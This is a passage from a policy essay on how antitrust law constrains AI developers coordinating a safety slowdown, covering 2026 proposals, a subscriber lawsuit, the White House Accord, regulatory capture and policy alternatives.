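Even under the rule of reason, safety is a difficult defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price and argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for the public. Defendants may show that an agreement makes a market work better, for example by giving customers a product they trust more, but they may not argue that competition itself is dangerous. Precautions that customers value therefore have some chance of helping a developer's defence, but those that protect other people, which the market neglects most, have very little.

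Authorities have punished rivals before for agreeing not to innovate, as El Financiero's *Cuando la seguridad en IA se convierte en un problema de competencia* (2026) points out. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring for years to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. They and Daimler, which escaped a fine by reporting the cartel, had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they knew how to. Both cases concerned agreements to be less careful, while supporters of an AI slowdown want companies to be more careful. But to an outsider, all three would look much like rivals promising to hold back a technology, so enforcers have reason to doubt companies' explanations.

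European law covers slowdowns more directly than American law does. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that limit "technical development" as well as those that fix prices. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) explains, in connection with pricing software, that the Commission can act against looser coordination or an exchange of information without proving a formal agreement. However, Article 101 exempts an agreement if the companies can prove that it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place.

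El Financiero's column cites Grant Murray, a British academic who compares the AI debate with earlier arguments over environmental agreements. Under its 2023 guidelines, the European Commission can count an environmental agreement's benefits to society at large when the customers who pay for it are among those who benefit. A catastrophe would hurt AI customers along with everyone else, so developers could make a similar argument, though nobody has tested it on AI. The column also warns that companies could announce safety principles without meeting any real standard, as some did with climate targets.

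### What rivals may already do together

Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984 and extended it to joint production in 1993, renaming it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The act protects joint research ventures by requiring courts to judge them under the rule of reason. It also limits successful antitrust plaintiffs to actual damages, instead of the usual triple, if the venture's members notify the government within 90 days of signing.

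Four developers could therefore set up a joint laboratory to study why models deceive their users, share its costs and publish its results. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict the members' other research, unless the restriction is needed to stop them misusing the venture's secrets. A promise by each developer to slow its own capability research is such a restriction, so Holland & Knight describes the protection as only partial.

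Developers can also warn one another of threats. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in a 2014 joint statement that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that the same reasoning applies to reports of incidents, weaknesses in models, malicious users and defensive techniques. Discussions of release dates, training budgets or the capabilities of unreleased models are much closer to what the law forbids, because companies compete on them. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller), a lawyer at the firm V&E argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver implies.

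That is probably right for research and warnings, but it doesn't help much with speed. The fear of falling behind drives a race, and sharing a list of dangerous bugs does nothing to ease that fear. A joint limit on training compute would ease it, but existing law makes such a limit risky.

### The requests of 2026

More than 1,300 people eventually signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' July 2026 statement asking for government help with slowing automated AI research. They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone.

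On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Holland & Knight lists training compute and the use of AI to improve AI among the things they might limit. Amodei conceded that some of this was "legally challenging" (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). He wanted the government to mediate, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day.

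Six days later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent every paying subscriber in the country. They argue that the companies agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, which made subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The complaint treats the July statement as an early stage of the coordination. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself. They also accept that companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

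The case looks weak on the public evidence. The executives expressed support for an idea but announced no terms, and Amodei asked for a legal waiver, which suggests he thought the companies could not go ahead without one. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after his essay, so subscribers would struggle to show a loss. But even a weak case can deter companies. If a slowdown made 20 million subscriptions worth $1 a month less for a year, the loss would be $240 million and triple damages would be $720 million. No court is known to have ruled on the merits.

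Officials disagreed about how much help the companies need. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, thought regulation combined with an antitrust exemption sounded like "moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust work, thought existing law could accommodate safety cooperation and offered a meeting to any developer with a concern. Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, who held the equivalent posts under President Biden, also saw no need for an exemption. Senators had tried earlier in the year to give AI companies a narrow exemption through the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

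By October the companies had gone further and approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse but also proposed a structure for safety talks until Washington takes the lead.

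Most antitrust specialists seem to favour guidance over an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) presents the views of a panel of experts, nearly all of whom opposed an exemption, while many wanted the agencies to explain what they would allow. A company can already describe a plan to the Justice Department and receive a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge it. The Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that the two agencies are also rewriting their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They issued the last version in 2000 and withdrew it in 2024. The Justice Department published guidance on AI in December 2026, but it covers how prosecutors should judge companies' compliance programmes, according to Eslinger's *Feds Outline Corporate AI Oversight In Prosecutor Memo* (2026).

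Guidance has a serious gap, because it doesn't bind private plaintiffs. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that oil companies could not defend a price-fixing scheme by showing that federal officials had known about it and approved. Only Congress can give that kind of protection, as it did in the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust suits when they follow a voluntary agreement supervised by the government. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the Act to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. A similar arrangement for AI would include officials in the talks, which Amodei considered helpful but not essential. It would also be the best safeguard against safety talks turning into talks about prices.

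In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned to legislation and proposed five principles for it. thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* notes that Amodei presents these as a minimum and opposes a sweeping federal override of state laws. Legislation also avoids the antitrust problem, because companies may lobby together for a law. If the law then requires all of them to slow down, they are obeying it and not an agreement with one another.

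### The White House Accord

On 29 September the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers: controls inside each company, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor and a committee of the board. The accord does not limit how fast companies develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as instructions to press ahead and "police yourselves".

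The four layers raise few antitrust problems because each company applies them to itself. The concern is the companies' further promise to meet regularly and "establish standards and best practices" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). Competitors who meet to discuss how long to test a model may end up discussing when to release it. They may also write a standard that favors themselves.

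Companies have used safety standards to shut out rivals before. In 1980 an American association was about to allow plastic pipes for electrical wiring in its widely used safety code. Makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join the association and attend its annual meeting, and the proposal lost by four votes. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel companies could not escape antitrust law by claiming they were only trying to influence government. An open process, in which small developers, customers and independent researchers also vote, would make such exclusion less likely. The Accord promises meetings only among participating companies.

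### How a safety rule can protect incumbents

The Accord also suggests that it might "make sense to codify these steps" in law later. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* argues that this would lock in the signatories' advantage, because they already have safety teams, outside evaluators and board committees, while smaller developers would have to build them from nothing. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes the same complaint about Amodei's proposals and expects heavy rules to hurt newcomers and open models most.

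Fixed compliance costs take a larger share of revenue from smaller developers. If a law requires every developer to spend $20 million a year on audits and paperwork, Anthropic would pay about 0.03 percent of its revenue at its third-quarter pace, while a developer with revenue of $100 million would pay 20 percent.

Incumbents can profit from a rule that raises their own costs if it raises their rivals' costs more. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained how in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). Suppose several small developers each sell 2 billion tasks a year. Each task costs them $1.00 to provide, and competition holds the price at $1.00. A large developer provides tasks for 70 cents each and sells 10 billion a year, for an annual profit of $3 billion. A new rule then makes every developer spend $500 million a year on safety checks, which adds 25 cents a task to the small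 developers' costs and 5 cents to the large one's. Some small developers leave, and the price rises to $1.25, at which the remaining ones break even. Even if the large developer's sales fall to 8 billion tasks, its profit rises to $3.9 billion.

Salop and Scheffman's condition is that the market price must rise by more than the firm's own average cost does. A company that uses this strategy can gain without selling at a loss, as it would in a price war, and without all its rivals closing, because it competes against firms with higher costs. In a standard example, which reached the Supreme Court in 1965, a small coal company accused the miners' union and the large mining companies of agreeing on high wages for the whole industry. The large companies used more machinery and less labour per ton, so the same wage hurt them less. They had also lobbied the government to set a high minimum wage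 for its coal suppliers. The Court held that the lobbying was lawful even if it was meant to destroy competitors.

Companies can also lobby for licences, which are worth more to their holders when fewer firms get them. In 2023 Altman recommended to a Senate committee that the government create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry comes to control the agency that regulates it. George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is the normal outcome, since a few firms with a lot at stake will organise more effectively than millions of customers who each lose a little.

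But in the worked example the large developer would gain just as much if the checks prevented a $1 trillion disaster. The calculation shows that the rule creates a rent, but not whether the rent is extractive, which depends on whether a cheaper or fairer rule could prevent the same harm. The companies' behaviour is also mixed evidence of capture. AI Central acknowledges that OpenAI opposed California's safety bills before changing its mind, and that the companies signed a 308-word accord with no penalties after calling for binding federal oversight. If they mainly wanted to shut out rivals, this was a poor way to do it quickly. Still, they may have that motive, which is a good reason to let people other than the incumbents write the details.

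### Rules that spare small developers

Legislators can limit costly duties to large companies. Illinois SB 315 has a revenue threshold of $500 million, and California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same figure for its strictest duties. A developer with revenue of $100 million would therefore avoid most of the burden in the example above.

A revenue threshold can miss dangerous models, because danger depends on what a model can do and not on its developer's revenue. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded after he left OpenAI, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. California's law also uses a compute threshold, covering models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. That threshold catches well-funded startups, but it becomes less effective as better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute.

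In *Safety versus Performance* (2025), Meena Jagadeesan, Michael Jordan and Jacob Steinhardt study how differing safety requirements affect newcomers. In their model, a well-known company risks damage to its reputation unless its AI is safe enough, so it has to train for both safety and performance, which partly conflict. A newcomer attracts less scrutiny and can concentrate on performance. They prove that the newcomer may need far less data than the well-known company to match its performance.

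A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a model trained on n examples has an error of 1/√n. The incumbent has unlimited data but devotes a tenth of it to safety, which leaves it with a permanent error of 0.1 squared, or 0.01. A newcomer that trains only for performance reaches 0.01 with 10,000 examples. If the newcomer has to devote a twentieth of its data to safety, it has a permanent error of 0.05 squared, or 0.0025, and needs about 18,000 examples to match the incumbent. If it faces the same requirement as the incumbent, it can get closer with more data but never catch up.

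A lighter rule for newcomers lowers the barrier to entry, but in this model it does so by letting them be less safe. That is a reasonable trade for a company whose chatbot might give bad legal advice, but a poor one for a company whose model could help someone build a weapon. Jagadeesan and her colleagues model reputation rather than law, and they represent AI with a simple statistical method, so their result suggests the direction of the effect but not its size.

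Lawmakers could instead hold all dangerous models to one standard and change who pays for the checks. If a public body tested the models and funded the tests with a levy on training compute, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute would pay a hundredth as much. The small developers in the earlier example would no longer need an extra 25 cents per task, and the large one would lose most of its gain.

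### Four policies compared

Governments have at least four ways to respond to concentrated profits and the dangers of a race. They could let developers merge, enforce antitrust law, impose a common rule or build a public developer. The table gives the likely direction of each option's effects.

| Policy | Effect on rents | Effect on safety | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow consolidation | Higher, mostly monopoly rent | Fewer rivals to race, but a larger prize and less pressure from customers | Few checks on the survivors |
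| Enforce antitrust law | Lower where exclusion causes them | Smaller prize, but possibly more racers | Slow, and may block useful agreements |
| Common rule | Depends on the design | Largest reduction in racing | Capture, and foreign developers outside the rule |
| Public developer | Lower if it publishes its models | Research that customers won't fund | Cost, and control by the state |

Race models support consolidation, with Gan and Bueno de Mesquita's team finding that fewer rivals usually means less danger. A merger would also save the cost of training two very similar models, and the combined company could spend the savings on safety. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another careful project and start helping it if that project came close to building highly capable AI first.

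But consolidation also makes winning more valuable. By Gan's figures, two developers competing for a prize three times as large as what each would keep anyway are slightly more dangerous than three competing for a prize equal to what each would keep. A government that announced it would allow mergers could therefore speed up the race before any took place, since every developer would want to be the buyer rather than the company bought. The merged firm would also have no obligation to spend its savings on safety.

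Antitrust enforcement can slow the race between AI developers if authorities choose their targets well. A case that ends an exclusive contract removes a monopoly rent, which makes winning the race less profitable, and it adds no competitor at the frontier unless the contract was keeping one out. Rules that help customers switch providers later also make an early lead less valuable. Breaking a leading developer in two, however, would add a competitor and probably speed up the race.

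Enforcement is also slow. A federal court ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised parts of the online advertising business. The judge did not decide on remedies until September 2026, and declined to order the sale of Google's ad exchange, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). In those 17 months, frontier developers replaced their leading models several times. California has passed its own ban on monopolisation, which takes effect in 2027 and will give plaintiffs another route.

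In the race models, a rule that binds every developer improves safety the most, and whether it also protects rents depends on what it limits. Suppose the leader trains with 1,000 units of compute and a follower with 500. If the rule allows each to double its compute every year, the leader keeps twice the follower's compute indefinitely, and keeps its innovation rent without having to earn it. If the rule instead limits every developer to 2,000 units next year, the follower can catch up while the leader waits at the limit, and the rent shrinks. A limit on the frontier is therefore better for competition than a limit on growth. It is also easier on small developers, because they would not reach it for years.

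An American rule would not cover Chinese developers, who are only months behind. Amodei proposes combining pacing with tighter chip controls and stronger protection against model theft, so that China does not take the lead during a slowdown. That might give American developers a year or so, though nobody can say how long such controls would work.

A public developer at the frontier would be very expensive. Anthropic now spends about $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, more than 25 times the budget of CERN, the European physics laboratory. A public developer would also add to the race if it competed with private ones. A cheaper version would stay a year or two behind the frontier. Two Swiss universities and the country's national supercomputing centre released an open model called Apertus in 2025. A similar project with a larger budget could give researchers full access to a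 capable model and offer customers an alternative that limits what private developers can charge for older abilities. It would do nothing about the race at the frontier, so it could complement a common rule but not replace one.

### Power that nobody can check

The strongest objection to consolidation concerns political power. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho 2025), an essay by an Oxford economist, describes how a few AI companies might come to dominate a country. In this scenario, governments that want growth and fear foreign rivals give AI companies their own legal regime. The companies use this advantage to buy into other industries, such as energy and logistics, and become part of the national security system. Eventually they can punish a company or a whole country by cutting off access to AI, much as a general strike cuts off labour. Governments and elites that no longer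 need many workers or soldiers would also have less reason to protect ordinary people's rights.

Carvalho presents this as an unlikely worst case and notes that the first part depends on how hard it is for others to catch up with the leading models. Companies that stay within months of the leaders are therefore a political safeguard as well as a check on prices, and a policy of consolidation would deliberately weaken that safeguard. A broad antitrust exemption for AI companies would also be a small step towards the separate legal regime at the start of his story.

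Defenders of consolidation can answer that the state could regulate the survivors like a utility. The United States regulated AT&T's telephone monopoly this way for most of the twentieth century, but the government still had to sue the company in 1974 to open its markets, and the break-up came only in 1984. An AI company could be harder to control. Nvidia already earns more in a day than the FTC spends in a year, and regulators would depend on the developer's own staff and models to understand what it was doing. If only one developer remained, regulators could not check its claims against a rival's results, and employees who objected to its conduct would have no other developer to work for.

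The objection also applies to a single public developer, since a government with exclusive control of the most capable AI would face few checks. It is weaker against a common rule, which leaves several companies to watch and criticise one another. A legislature can also repeal a limit on the pace of development that proves unnecessary, whereas American courts have been reluctant to break up large technology companies even after finding that they broke the law.
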